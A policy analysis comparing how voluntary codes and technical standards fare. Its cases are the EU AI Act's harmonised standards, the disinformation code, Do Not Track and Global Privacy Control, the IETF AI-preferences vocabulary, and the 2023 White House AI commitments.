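The boards asked the committee to have a small drafting group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. This moved JTC 21 closer to the method of the general-purpose code, in which a few people write and many comment. The narrower task was also much easier to judge than the original ten subjects, because anyone could check whether the group had finished a draft.

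The boards also let CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and publish the standard if the national bodies voted in favour at the public enquiry. JTC 21 would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

Delaying the handling of comments matters more than skipping the vote. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes a general reform that cuts the formal vote to four weeks anyway, while answering hundreds of comments can take far longer. But suppose a consumer group finds during the enquiry that a draft on risk management overlooks harm to children. The working group would normally have to consider the comment before the final vote, but under the emergency procedure national bodies could reject the whole draft or accept it with the gap. If they accepted it and the Commission cited it, companies could rely on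 that version until a better one appeared.

MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people involved opposed this trade, and CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that several committee members had warned it could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The committee's chair worked with the convenors and project leaders to plan how to carry out the measures while taking the experts' concerns into account. The chair could not cancel the boards' decision but could influence how much the working groups lost.

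The objectors had a reasonable point. Consensus is slow partly because drafters have to answer people who disagree with them, and a standard with a presumption of conformity will affect people who never joined the committee. But without any standard, companies would have had to interpret the Act's broad requirements alone. A flawed first version might have been better than that, provided the second came soon.

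The measures have produced no clear success so far. The quality management standard moved fastest, but its working group agreed on the text the day the boards began their meeting, so the small drafting groups can't have helped. Although its drafters had approved the draft unanimously, it took a long time to get from the public enquiry to legal effect. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and the Commission announced the citation almost nine months later, on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión*.

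### One standard cited and the duties postponed

Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development. The published ones include the quality management standard and the one on AI ethicists, which is outside the ten subjects the Commission requested. The risk management standard, which the Commission did request, was still a draft. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

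| Subject | November 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Entering public enquiry | Published and cited |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Working group reconsidering disputed points | Draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | New scope approved | Draft |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | New scope approved | No citation reported |
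| Datasets and bias (two standards) | Working drafts expected in December | No citation reported |
| Cybersecurity | With the Commission for preview before the enquiry | No citation reported |

According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. The presumption doesn't cover risk management, data or human oversight, so the company still has to work out for itself what the Act demands in those areas.

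The committee has more time because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI. Most of them were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates so that the necessary standards could be in place. Duties for systems in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and border management will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Council of member states gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

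Legal backing is supposed to push drafters to finish standards, because companies will want guidance before their duties begin. Here, the duties were delayed partly because the guidance wasn't ready. The delay was understandable, since it would have been harsh to penalise companies for misreading broad requirements when the promised detail didn't exist. But if companies expect another delay whenever the standards are late, those facing high compliance costs have less reason to help finish them.

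Some effects will outlast the postponement, because companies whose systems are in service before the new dates generally have to comply only if they later change the design significantly. An employer could start using a hiring system in November 2027 and keep it for years without the high-risk duties applying, as long as its design didn't change significantly. The rules for public authorities are different, and according to Mondaq it is unclear whether their dates have moved.

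The technology will also have changed by the time the duties apply. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's performance measures, including accuracy and robustness, suit AI agents poorly because agents take long series of actions with little supervision. They also worry that industry's large role in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. If JTC 21 publishes its standard on accuracy and robustness as a first version and leaves the comments for later, agents may be among the first issues the next version has to address.

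In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the EU's standard-setting rules, which it said would cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four. The changes would set clearer deadlines, let other standards bodies contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, and clarify when the Commission could use "common specifications", its fallback when standards aren't ready. Parliament and the Council still have to agree. A credible fallback would give a slow committee more reason to hurry than another deadline would, especially if its members expected the Commission's specifications to be stricter than their own standards.

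## The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation since 2018

The EU's code on disinformation shows how companies treat a text before any law supports it. The EU's AI code and JTC 21's standards don't show this, because their drafters had a law in mind from the start. Facebook, Google, Twitter and later Microsoft and TikTok worked first under a loose disinformation code from 2018 and then under a detailed one from 2022, which gained legal weight in 2025 with almost no change in its wording.

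### The loose text of 2018

The code came from a forum that the Commission convened in 2018. Platforms and advertising associations formed a working group that wrote the text, while people from the media, universities and civil society sat on a "sounding board" that could only advise. The forum was not a multi-stakeholder body by the stricter definition in the opening section, because only industry wrote the text. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed in October 2018, Microsoft in 2019 and TikTok in 2020.

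The *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* contained 15 commitments on advertising, political ads, fake accounts, help for users and access for researchers. Many required very little. For example, signatories would "encourage" research into disinformation and make "reasonable efforts" towards disclosing who paid for ads on political issues. Another section was meant to provide key performance indicators, but these consisted mainly of an annual report that "may include" details of what the company had done. A signatory could drop any commitment at any time by giving notice. If it ignored one, the other signatories could at most invite it to leave.

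### Why nobody could check the results

According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), Facebook reported after the first year that it had disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in one quarter, and Google reported that it had acted 314,288 times against EU advertising accounts for misrepresentation. But Facebook did not show how many of the fake accounts were aimed at Europeans. Google's figure came from a general policy on misleading ads, so it could include actions unrelated to disinformation, such as those against sellers of fake diet pills.

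Undefined terms made it even harder to compare companies. The platforms had promised to define "issue-based advertising" (ads about subjects such as health or the economy that don't back a candidate), but only Facebook did so. The Commission also suspected that the vagueness put off potential signatories because they could not tell what they would be committing to, which runs against the idea that vague texts attract signatures.

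The signatories had also promised to choose an independent organisation to review their reports. They never did, and the Commission called this a breach of the code. This was one of the few promises specific enough for an outsider to be sure it had been broken. The signatories suffered no penalty. The only sanction was expulsion, which made little sense when all of them were at fault.

Before the European elections of May 2019, the main platforms began labelling political ads in the EU and opened searchable libraries of them. The Commission had singled out political ads, ad placement and fake accounts for close monitoring before the vote. The platforms made slower progress on helping users and researchers, which the Commission had not singled out. The code's wording was loose in all five areas, so the Commission's attention probably made more difference than the text, though the measures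 that lagged may also have been harder to carry out.

### The Commission's guidance and the honest broker

In May 2021 the European Commission (2021) issued guidance on how the signatories should rewrite the code. The Commission wanted more specific commitments, figures for each member state and a report every six months from the services with the most users and the highest risks. The guidance listed what the figures should measure, such as the number of fact-checks and the outcome of users' appeals. Companies would have to publicly justify opting out of any relevant commitment. The first draft of the revised code was due that autumn.

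This made the drafters' task more specific without making it smaller. The guidance extended the code to foreign influence operations and to falsehoods that people share in good faith. It also linked the code to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which was then only a proposal. Under the proposal, very large platforms would have a legal duty to assess and reduce the risks of disinformation, and the Commission wanted the new code to become an official code of conduct under the law. Because the same document made the task more specific and raised the prospect of legal backing, it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

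The signatories hired two outsiders to help with the drafting, according to EUbusiness. Valdani, Vicari and Associates (VVA), a consultancy, facilitated the process. VVA had already studied the old code's faults for the Commission and proposed indicators to fix them. Oreste Pollicino, a professor of constitutional law at Bocconi University in Milan, served as "honest broker". The title suggests that his role included the brokerage Tallberg expects of chairs.

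Pollicino had a weaker position than the chairs of the AI code, because he worked for the companies and organisations that had to agree on the text. The group had also become more diverse, with fact-checkers and campaigners joining the platforms. On 16 June 2022, 34 signatories accepted the new text, more than twice as many as had signed the old one. A trusted go-between may well have helped them agree. But the Commission's guidance had already set out most of what was new, so the specific task deserves at least as much credit.

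### One commitment before and after

*The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022) has 128 specific measures, grouped under 44 commitments by the European Commission's count. Both this code and the 2018 code begin with a commitment to stop disinformation from earning advertising money, so they are easy to compare.

| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "Disrupt advertising and monetization incentives" for behaviour such as misrepresenting oneself | "Defund the dissemination of Disinformation" and improve the controls on which content can earn money and where ads appear |
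| Measures | Four options, to use "as appropriate" | Numbered measures that a signatory must take to satisfy the commitment |
| Evidence | An annual report that "may include" enforcement activity | Written answers and numerical indicators |
| Dates | Annual report | Measures in place within six months, first report within seven, then one every six months from the largest services |
| Opting out | Allowed, with no duty to explain | Allowed if the commitment isn't relevant, with reasons |

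An outsider could now tell when a company was late and which questions it had not answered. But the commitment still did not limit how much advertising money could reach disinformation sites. A platform could take every required step, report on time that these sites were still receiving advertising money, and keep its commitment. The added precision mostly concerned what companies had to do and report rather than the results they had to achieve.

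### What the reviews found

The companies published their first reports under the new text in early 2023. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) examined the reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter and found that the companies had only partly met their reporting duties. Mündges and Park also wrote the CoP Monitor, which treats each item a company must report as a separate request and checks whether the answer is complete and relevant. According to the Irish news site The Journal, 55 per cent of the requests for written information had missing or inadequate answers, as did 64 per cent of the requests for figures.

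The CoP Monitor also graded each chapter of the code, and only political advertising reached "adequate". The chapters on researchers and fact-checkers received especially low grades. Still, Park told EDMO Ireland that the reports showed "great progress" and that platforms were taking action.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that did nothing and fully admitted it would score well. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, therefore assessed compliance and effectiveness separately in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). It looked at eight core commitments over the first half of 2024 and concluded that Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were all doing too little, as Desmarais reported in *Big Tech isn’t doing enough to fight disinformation, EDMO says* (2025).

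The European association of fact-checkers, EFCSN (2024), was harsher. It found most large platforms far from meeting their commitments and accused some of misdescribing their policies to look compliant. Its members have a financial interest in the platforms' compliance, because the code promises them fair payment for their work. *Accountability in name only* (2026), which combines company reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, found that fact-checkers still had only a peripheral role.

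The detailed text clearly improved reporting. In 2020 the Commission could not tell how well the code was working, but three years later two researchers could calculate the share of required answers that was missing. There is much less evidence that the text improved conduct. The reviews show that performance was poor after 2022, but nobody collected comparable figures before then, so a modest improvement could have gone unmeasured. On fact-checking, where the code asked platforms to pay and work with outsiders, any improvement was too small to satisfy the people it was meant to help.

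### Twitter's exit and the cuts of 2025

Twitter, which had signed the code before Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022, left it in 2023. According to Time's *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says*, it was the only major platform to submit an incomplete first report, which was short of data and contained no commitment to empower fact-checkers. The code's detailed text had made those gaps easy to see. But Twitter had been the least willing of the large platforms even under the 2018 code, when it alone declined two of the 15 commitments, and the change of owner may be enough to explain its departure.

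The other large platforms stayed, and in January 2025 the signatories applied to turn the code into a code of conduct under the DSA. The European Commission and the board of national regulators agreed on 13 February, and the change took effect on 1 July. Independent auditors now check every year whether the largest services keep their commitments, and the code is a benchmark for judging whether a platform has reduced its risks as the DSA requires. Companies can still choose whether to sign and which measures to accept, so Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* slightly overstates the new code's force in describing it as legally binding. Its legal weight is closer to that of the AI code.

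The signatories' own account, the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *The Code*, describes the changes to the text as technical, apart from minimal ones in the preamble. The 2022 preamble had encouraged signatories to add commitments over time. An important change in the new one also let them unsubscribe from any that had ceased to be "relevant, pertinent and practicable", a description that could fit almost any measure a company found expensive. Signatories could also submit a shorter list of commitments with the application for legal status, and the Commission would assess the code on the basis of that list.

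They made full use of this. Democracy Reporting International (2025) counted what each of 11 services had signed up to in 2022 and in 2025. Its totals for single services run as high as 114, so they must include individual measures as well as the broader commitments. Adding up the services of each company gives these figures:

| Company | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Bing, advertising, LinkedIn) | 223 | 103 | −54% |
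| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google (advertising, Search, YouTube) | 226 | 155 | −31% |
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp) | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Total | 855 | 583 | −32% |

The most visible damage was to cooperation with fact-checkers. EFCSN's *Statement on Platforms' Reduced Commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) reported that Google, YouTube and LinkedIn had left the entire chapter on fact-checking, and Democracy Reporting International reported that Bing had too. Meta kept its fact-checking measures but hinted that this might soon change.

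### Exact wording or approaching consequences?

The timing suggests that consequences mattered more to companies than precise wording. If they had objected mainly to the wording, they could have refused it in June 2022, but TikTok signed up to 114 items and Facebook to 112. They worked under that wording for two and a half years and cut their commitments only when audits were about to begin. The model of a signing firm predicts such cuts when a penalty is added to an already precise text. Most companies didn't have to leave the code altogether because it let them refuse one measure at a time.

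Some of the cuts may instead have been housekeeping that was convenient to do at the time of the application for legal status. Microsoft, which cut the most, had banned political ads in 2019 and had little use for measures on how to label them. A raw count also gives a trivial measure the same weight as an expensive one. But housekeeping can't easily explain the cuts to the fact-checking chapter, which was plainly relevant to a search engine or a video platform.

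In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to office, and Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Political pressure may have made it easier for companies to drop commitments in Europe too. But Meta cut its commitments the least, which suggests that this pressure was not the main cause, since Meta would then be expected to have cut the most.

Exact wording probably still contributed to companies dropping commitments, because an auditor can only test a promise specific enough to be broken. If the 2018 text had gained the same legal status, a company could have satisfied the auditors by pointing to its "reasonable efforts" and would have had less reason to drop anything. Precise wording did little to drive companies away while breaking the code had almost no consequences, but it made the prospect of an audit more worrying.

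Several companies responded to the audits by withdrawing their fact-checking commitments rather than starting to keep them. This had few consequences for them because they remained signatories. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) criticises platforms that had ignored commitments for years for now formally abandoning them while still presenting themselves as active members. It considers the text itself fit for purpose. It is harder for companies to drop commitments in this way under the AI code, because the duties behind a rejected chapter still apply.

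## Web signals for refusing tracking and AI training

The disinformation code covered problems ranging from fake accounts to political ads. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) set a much narrower task in September 2011, when it formed a group to define a signal by which web users could refuse tracking. Browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates took part, and a law professor who had served two US presidents later came in to broker a deal. The group was a good test of whether a specific task and a capable chair could get companies to accept an obligation without a law. When W3C closed it in January 2019, most companies that tracked people could still ignore the signal.

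A much smaller group later wrote a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, which became enforceable under California's privacy rules. Since 2025 the IETF has been working on signals that let publishers state whether AI companies may use their content. It helps to separate each signal's format and meaning from whether anyone has to obey it.

### Do Not Track had a format but no agreed meaning

When someone opens a news site, their browser usually also loads ads and invisible code from other companies. A company whose code runs on thousands of sites can build up a record of what that person reads. Do Not Track was a browser setting that added a short line, called a header, to every request the browser sent. Companies that received the header could still track the person.

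According to LWN, a technology news site, Microsoft added the setting to Internet Explorer in March 2011, Apple added it to Safari a month later, and Google added it to Chrome in November 2012. Some browsers therefore sent the signal before the W3C group existed.

The group wrote two documents. The first defined the signal's format and was substantially complete in 2013, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The second, eventually published as *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), set out what a site had to do to honour the signal. The second document's editors over the years included employees of Google and of CDT, which later criticised the drafts of the EU's AI code.

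The group's mandate was specific about the engineering but vague about the policy. Outside observers could easily have agreed on whether the group had delivered a format. They would have struggled to judge the compliance text, because the group had to agree on what compliance meant and nobody had told it what counted as tracking.

### Peter Swire's attempt to broker a deal

The group was far from consensus by the end of 2012, according to IAPP's *Swire leaves DNT group*, which summarises an Adweek report and puts the membership at 110. Future of Privacy Forum's *Do Not Track May Be Back on Track* describes advertisers accusing advocates of trying to undermine online advertising, and advocates accusing advertisers of bad faith.

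On 28 November W3C (2012) appointed Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked in the Clinton and Obama administrations, as co-chair. He took over the compliance text from Aleecia McDonald, a privacy researcher, while Matthias Schunter of Intel remained responsible for the format. Swire had the expertise and worked for neither side, though EFF, a digital rights group, noted that he had criticised the ad industry's self-regulation that summer. Neither side expected much from the talks. IAPP's *W3C appoints Swire, looks to jumpstart DNT* (2012) quotes Jeffrey Chester, a privacy campaigner, calling them "a sinking ship", and reports that Stuart Ingis of the Digital Advertising Alliance considered the process broken.

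Swire got further than predicted. The group worked out a roadmap towards a public proposal, and by June 2013 it had a draft that Jaffe, W3C's chief executive, credited Swire with guiding. The ad industry then put forward a rival text, in which it proposed only to "de-identify" the data of people who sent the signal. MediaPost reported that for much of the previous two years, the industry had been willing to stop showing those people targeted ads.

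Suppose a person reads about diabetes on one site and then opens a news site that uses the same ad company. Under the industry's earlier offer, the company would not have used the diabetes page to choose an ad for the news site. Under the industry's new text, the company could apparently have kept using the record of that visit after removing anything that identified the reader.

Swire and Schunter rejected this proposal as contrary to the group's aims and to the weight of its consensus. Some ad executives then threatened to reject any standard the group produced, and the chairs had no way to make advertisers honour one.

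Swire resigned that summer to join President Obama's review of intelligence agencies, as AdExchanger's *Peter Swire, Brought In To Save ‘Do Not Track’ Working Group, Resigns* reported, and W3C had no replacement ready. The Digital Advertising Alliance left the group in September. The advertisers' opposition had hardened while Swire was still chair, so his departure can't explain it, though it may have ended any hope of a compromise.

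### Five more years without the advertisers

The remaining members brought both texts to the stage at which W3C invites developers to try out a draft, the format in August 2015 and the compliance text in April 2016. IAPP's *Do Not Track 2.0* describes how the group also changed the format to support different compliance texts. The format therefore no longer depended on a single definition of tracking, but different sites could then treat the same signal differently.

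By 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track (DNT) header. Only Microsoft's had a built-in way for sites to record that a user had agreed to an exception; the others needed an add-on. The final version of the format, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, says there had not been enough deployment to justify going further and no sign of planned support. Draft wording in an email from Fielding, a participant, said more bluntly that too few W3C members had been willing to implement the standard.

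Arvind Narayanan, a privacy researcher who took part in the Do Not Track talks, later argued that they could have succeeded only if failure had been worse for the ad industry than a deal. Secure Privacy, a company that sells consent software, quotes him and adds that the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed the signal but never received the power to enforce it. An advertiser that walked out of the talks lost very little, whereas AI companies later faced legal pressure under Article 56 to reach a deal.

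The record supports the research on specific goals. The group finished the format, which was the specific part of its task, in about two years. It also completed a compliance text after the strongest opponents had left, but the text had little practical value because those opponents ran much of the tracking.

### Global Privacy Control in California

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is also a short message that a browser sends to every site. A small coalition of publishers, browser makers and privacy groups launched it in 2020. They did not need the ad industry's agreement, because the California Consumer Privacy Act already let people tell a business to stop selling their personal information. The state's rules required businesses to treat a browser signal of this kind as such a request. The specification could be short because California had already defined a "sale" and decided what a business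 had to do.

In June 2021 California's Attorney General began investigating whether large online retailers kept selling data about people who used GPC, according to Compliance Chief 360's *Sephora To Pay $1.2M for CCPA Violations In Industrywide Enforcement Sweep*. The cosmetics retailer Sephora settled for $1.2 million in August 2022. Hogan Lovells' *California Attorney General settles with Sephora in first CCPA fine* calls this the first public case under the CCPA to end in a monetary penalty.

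The California Attorney General alleged that Sephora had sold customers' information without telling them or letting them opt out. The company had let other firms' trackers collect the information in return for benefits such as targeted advertising and cheaper analytics. According to Crowell & Moring's *$1.2 Million CCPA Settlement with Sephora Focuses on Sale of Personal Information*, Sephora had to pay $1.2 million, state in its privacy policy that it sold data, honour Global Privacy Control (GPC) signals, revise its contracts with service providers and report to the Attorney General. ZwillGen's *CCPA’s First Enforcement Action Highlights Global Privacy Controls* (2022) adds that the company agreed to two years of monitoring. On the day of the settlement, the Attorney General also sent notices to other businesses he accused of ignoring such signals.

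Sephora told Courthouse News that the Act does not use "sale" in its traditional sense. A similar argument had divided the Do Not Track group, over whether users had refused the ordinary use of ad trackers. In California, a statute defined the term and an official could apply the definition, so the advertisers' disagreement no longer caused delay.

Inside Privacy's *California Attorney General announces first CCPA settlement* criticised the Attorney General for not addressing open questions about GPC's status under later amendments to the Act. Because Sephora settled, no court answered them. In 2025 the health publisher Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million and the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, both partly for failing to honour opt-outs, including GPC signals.

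Do Not Track and GPC were drafted similarly but had different legal backing, so comparing them comes close to testing how much the law matters. The comparison favours the view that legal backing matters most, but the two efforts also differed in other ways. GPC requests something narrower than an end to tracking, and its designers had seen Do Not Track fail. A handful of penalties also can't show how many sites now comply, and $1.2 million is a small sum for a large retailer. Drafting still helped, because a right to refuse by browser signal is hard to enforce until browsers and websites recognise the same signal.

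### What the AI Preferences group has to deliver

Publishers have a similar problem with AI companies, whose crawlers copy web pages to train models or to answer users' questions. Publishers' main tool is robots.txt, a file in which a site lists which crawlers may visit which pages. It covers only access, so a publisher that allows a crawler has no standard way to state what the company may do with the page.

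The IETF approved a working group on this problem on 7 January 2025, after a workshop in September 2024. Its chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, also wrote the *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026). They run the meetings and judge consensus, while other people edit the drafts.

The charter in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* calls for a vocabulary of preferences, a way to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. Both main documents were due by the end of August 2025. The charter excludes technical enforcement, systems for identifying crawlers, registries of preferences, and auditing of AI training. Few bodies in these cases have had such a specific mandate.

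The vocabulary is easiest to follow through an example based on the September 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*. A recipe site could publish this line:

`train-ai=n, search=y`

A company that reads it learns that the site refuses the use of its recipes to train generative AI models but allows them to appear in search results. The company may still train a model on the recipes if only its search engine uses that model, because permission for search overrides the refusal of training. An AI-written summary of a recipe counts as "AI use" rather than search, and the site has expressed no preference on AI use. The result is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on what the company should then do. If the site allowed AI use in one place and refused it in another, the refusal would normally take precedence.

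### Why the vocabulary is late

In June 2025 the chairs reported that the group was nearly finished. After a two-day meeting in July, Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) described reasonable consensus with two issues outstanding. Paul Keller, one of the vocabulary's editors, works with Open Future, which had written the original proposal. In September the chairs asked for final objections, and several participants raised fundamental ones. On 23 September the IETF moved both deadlines back a year.

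IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) gives the chairs' account of what went wrong. Participants had pointed out that AI is a technique with many uses, including translation and search. So refusing "AI" was a bit like refusing to let anyone process a page with a particular programming language. The group switched to categories based on what a company does with the content, but these have kept changing too.

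| Date | Training | AI-generated answers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Training or fine-tuning a foundation model | Any output that an AI-based system presents | Links with verbatim excerpts |
| April 2026 | Producing or refining any AI model | "AI input" category under discussion | "Verbatim" removed; room for translation |
| September 2026 | Changing the learned parameters of a generative model | Giving a generative model content that the user did not directly provide | Links with excerpts; translation included, summaries excluded |

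According to IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), a poll at the Toronto meeting strongly favoured a broad definition of training that covered AI models in general, and participants agreed to avoid the word "parameters". But the September draft's definition covers only generative models and uses the word again. In the IETF, preferences expressed at a meeting need confirmation on the mailing list, so a clear majority in the room is not final.

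Search has been difficult because publishers want to refuse training without disappearing from search results, while search companies train and use AI models to produce those results. According to the March minutes (IETF, 2026), Nottingham said the group had come to understand that essentially all search now has AI "under the covers". Some participants saw an imbalance of power if refusing training could cause a site to drop out of search.

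The conflict over AI answers was even sharper. In Toronto, participants who wanted a category for them cited data indicating that crawling for AI answers was replacing traditional search traffic, which hurts small publishers that depend on visitors. They also complained of "Frankenstein recipes", in which a model had garbled what a publisher wrote. An opponent replied that controlling how people use information after publication conflicts with the bargain behind the open web. The group has not decided whether, under the September compromise, a user who pastes a link into a chatbot has "directly provided" the page.

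The group also tried a catch-all category for automated processing, so that publishers could refuse uses nobody had thought of yet. Critics warned that it would cover screen readers and other tools for disabled people. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an unofficial AI-generated record of the November meetings, reports that the group failed to agree on the category and that the editors would probably remove it. One participant recalled an earlier IETF group whose very specific preferences were never widely used.

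By March 2026 the chairs were aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product", but the group also missed its new August deadline. The September draft carries a warning that none of its contents reflect consensus. In early November Nottingham circulated an agenda for a meeting in San Francisco and asked members about another in February 2027, according to the group's IETF mailing list.

This result fits poorly with the prediction that a narrow product and a deadline help a group to finish. The members may want different things, as happened with the Do Not Track compliance text. The subject is also hard to define because AI products changed while the group was writing about them, and better incentives would not have solved that problem.

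### A preference that nobody has to follow

Keller and Thomson state that a company receiving a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it. A company could read `train-ai=n`, correctly record that the site had refused training, and still train on the page without violating the specification. In *Understanding preferences*, a message to the group's mailing list, Thomson acknowledged a lot of confusion about what the document achieves. In Toronto, Krishnan presented new text to clarify that the document was meant to ensure recipients understood a preference and did not require them to comply with it.

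Participants have argued over the vocabulary as if it might become law, even though leaving out any duty to obey should have made agreement easier. One proposed stating that a website's terms of use would prevail over its signals "as a matter of law", and others objected that the IETF should not rank legal instruments. People concerned about libraries and universities wanted a list of acceptable reasons to ignore a preference, because cautious institutions might otherwise treat a refusal as final even where copyright law allows the use.

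They had some reason to expect legal consequences. Internet Society's *AI Preferences (aipref)* links the IETF group's work to Measure 1.3 in the copyright chapter of the EU's AI code, under which signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt, including later versions that the IETF shows to be workable. Potaroo's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts* records that the group's second document would update the robots.txt standard. At the November 2025 meetings, one participant argued that the Commission would probably treat the result as binding through the code. Keller disputed that current EU law made any of this work mandatory.

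Keller is right that no EU law requires companies to follow a vocabulary the IETF hasn't finished. But the other participant's worry is reasonable, because a company that relies on the code to prove compliance would find it hard to ignore a signal the code covers. Publishers therefore have a reason to hold out for broad categories, and AI companies have a reason to want narrow ones, which may be delaying the format that any legal duty would depend on. If the group publishes and the Commission takes the wider view, `train-ai=n` will carry legal weight for companies that signed the copyright chapter. For Meta and xAI, which did not sign it, the AI Office would have to decide whether ignoring the same signal was compatible with the Act itself.

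## The White House commitments of 2023 and the voluntary accords of 2026

Unlike the EU's AI code, the safety promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were not backed by law, so they show how companies treat a loosely worded text when breaking it has few consequences. Between September and December 2026, companies backed three more voluntary texts after invitations from the US president, the French president and the British king.

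### Eight promises in three rounds

The Biden administration secured its promises directly from the companies, in three rounds. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) lists the companies in each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed up in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

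The table's right-hand column shows how many yes-or-no questions Wang and colleagues later used to score each promise. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| Promise | What the companies said they would do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders probe models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | 3 |
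| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 4 |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights, including from insiders | 3 |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities | 2 |
| Content provenance | Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limits, suitable uses and safety test results | 7 |
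| Societal risk research | Empower safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, protect children | 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 3 |

It was hard to tell which models these promises covered. The July text applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the promises would soon cover almost every leading model. If it meant the day of each new release, a company could avoid them for years by releasing models slightly weaker than the leader's. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. Companies then no longer gained by staying just behind a rival, but they could still release a smaller model with a new and dangerous skill without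 the promises covering it. Both versions also left open how to decide which of two models was more powerful "overall".

### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the companies had kept their promises, but the text included no test for this. They therefore turned each of 30 phrases from it into a yes-or-no question. For example, the seventh promise begins "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and goes on to cover safety research, privacy and children. They split it into four questions, one of which was whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams.

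With 16 companies and 30 questions, they had 480 scores to assign. For each one, they searched by hand and with an AI search tool for documents that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase described, and zero otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count, so each company could influence its score by choosing what to publish.

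The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 per cent). On six of the eight promises, at least one company got full marks, and on five, at least one company got no points.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all of at least 60 per cent. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and all had signed in the first round. But these were large companies with many models to write about, so their scores can't show whether joining the forum or signing early made a difference. Apple had only about five months between signing and the cut-off date.

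The worst results were for model weight security, on which companies averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned only about half of the 15 points available to them across three questions.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. They also had a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, since a full description of a company's defences would help anyone planning to steal its model weights.

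The scores can also make the promises look more effective than they were. The AI search tool searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for work it was already doing. This is the baseline problem that Downs and colleagues found with treaties. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report six months after making such promises, partly to show whether they have changed anything. Without such reports, the average score of 53 per cent is weak evidence of what the White House achieved.

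### Were the more precise promises kept more often?

The scores show no benefit from precision. The promise on model weights scored worst, although it was one of the more concrete ones, with measures such as programmes to detect insider threats and limits on which staff could access the weights. By comparison, "advancing AI safety research" is so loose that a company could satisfy it with modest work it would have done anyway.

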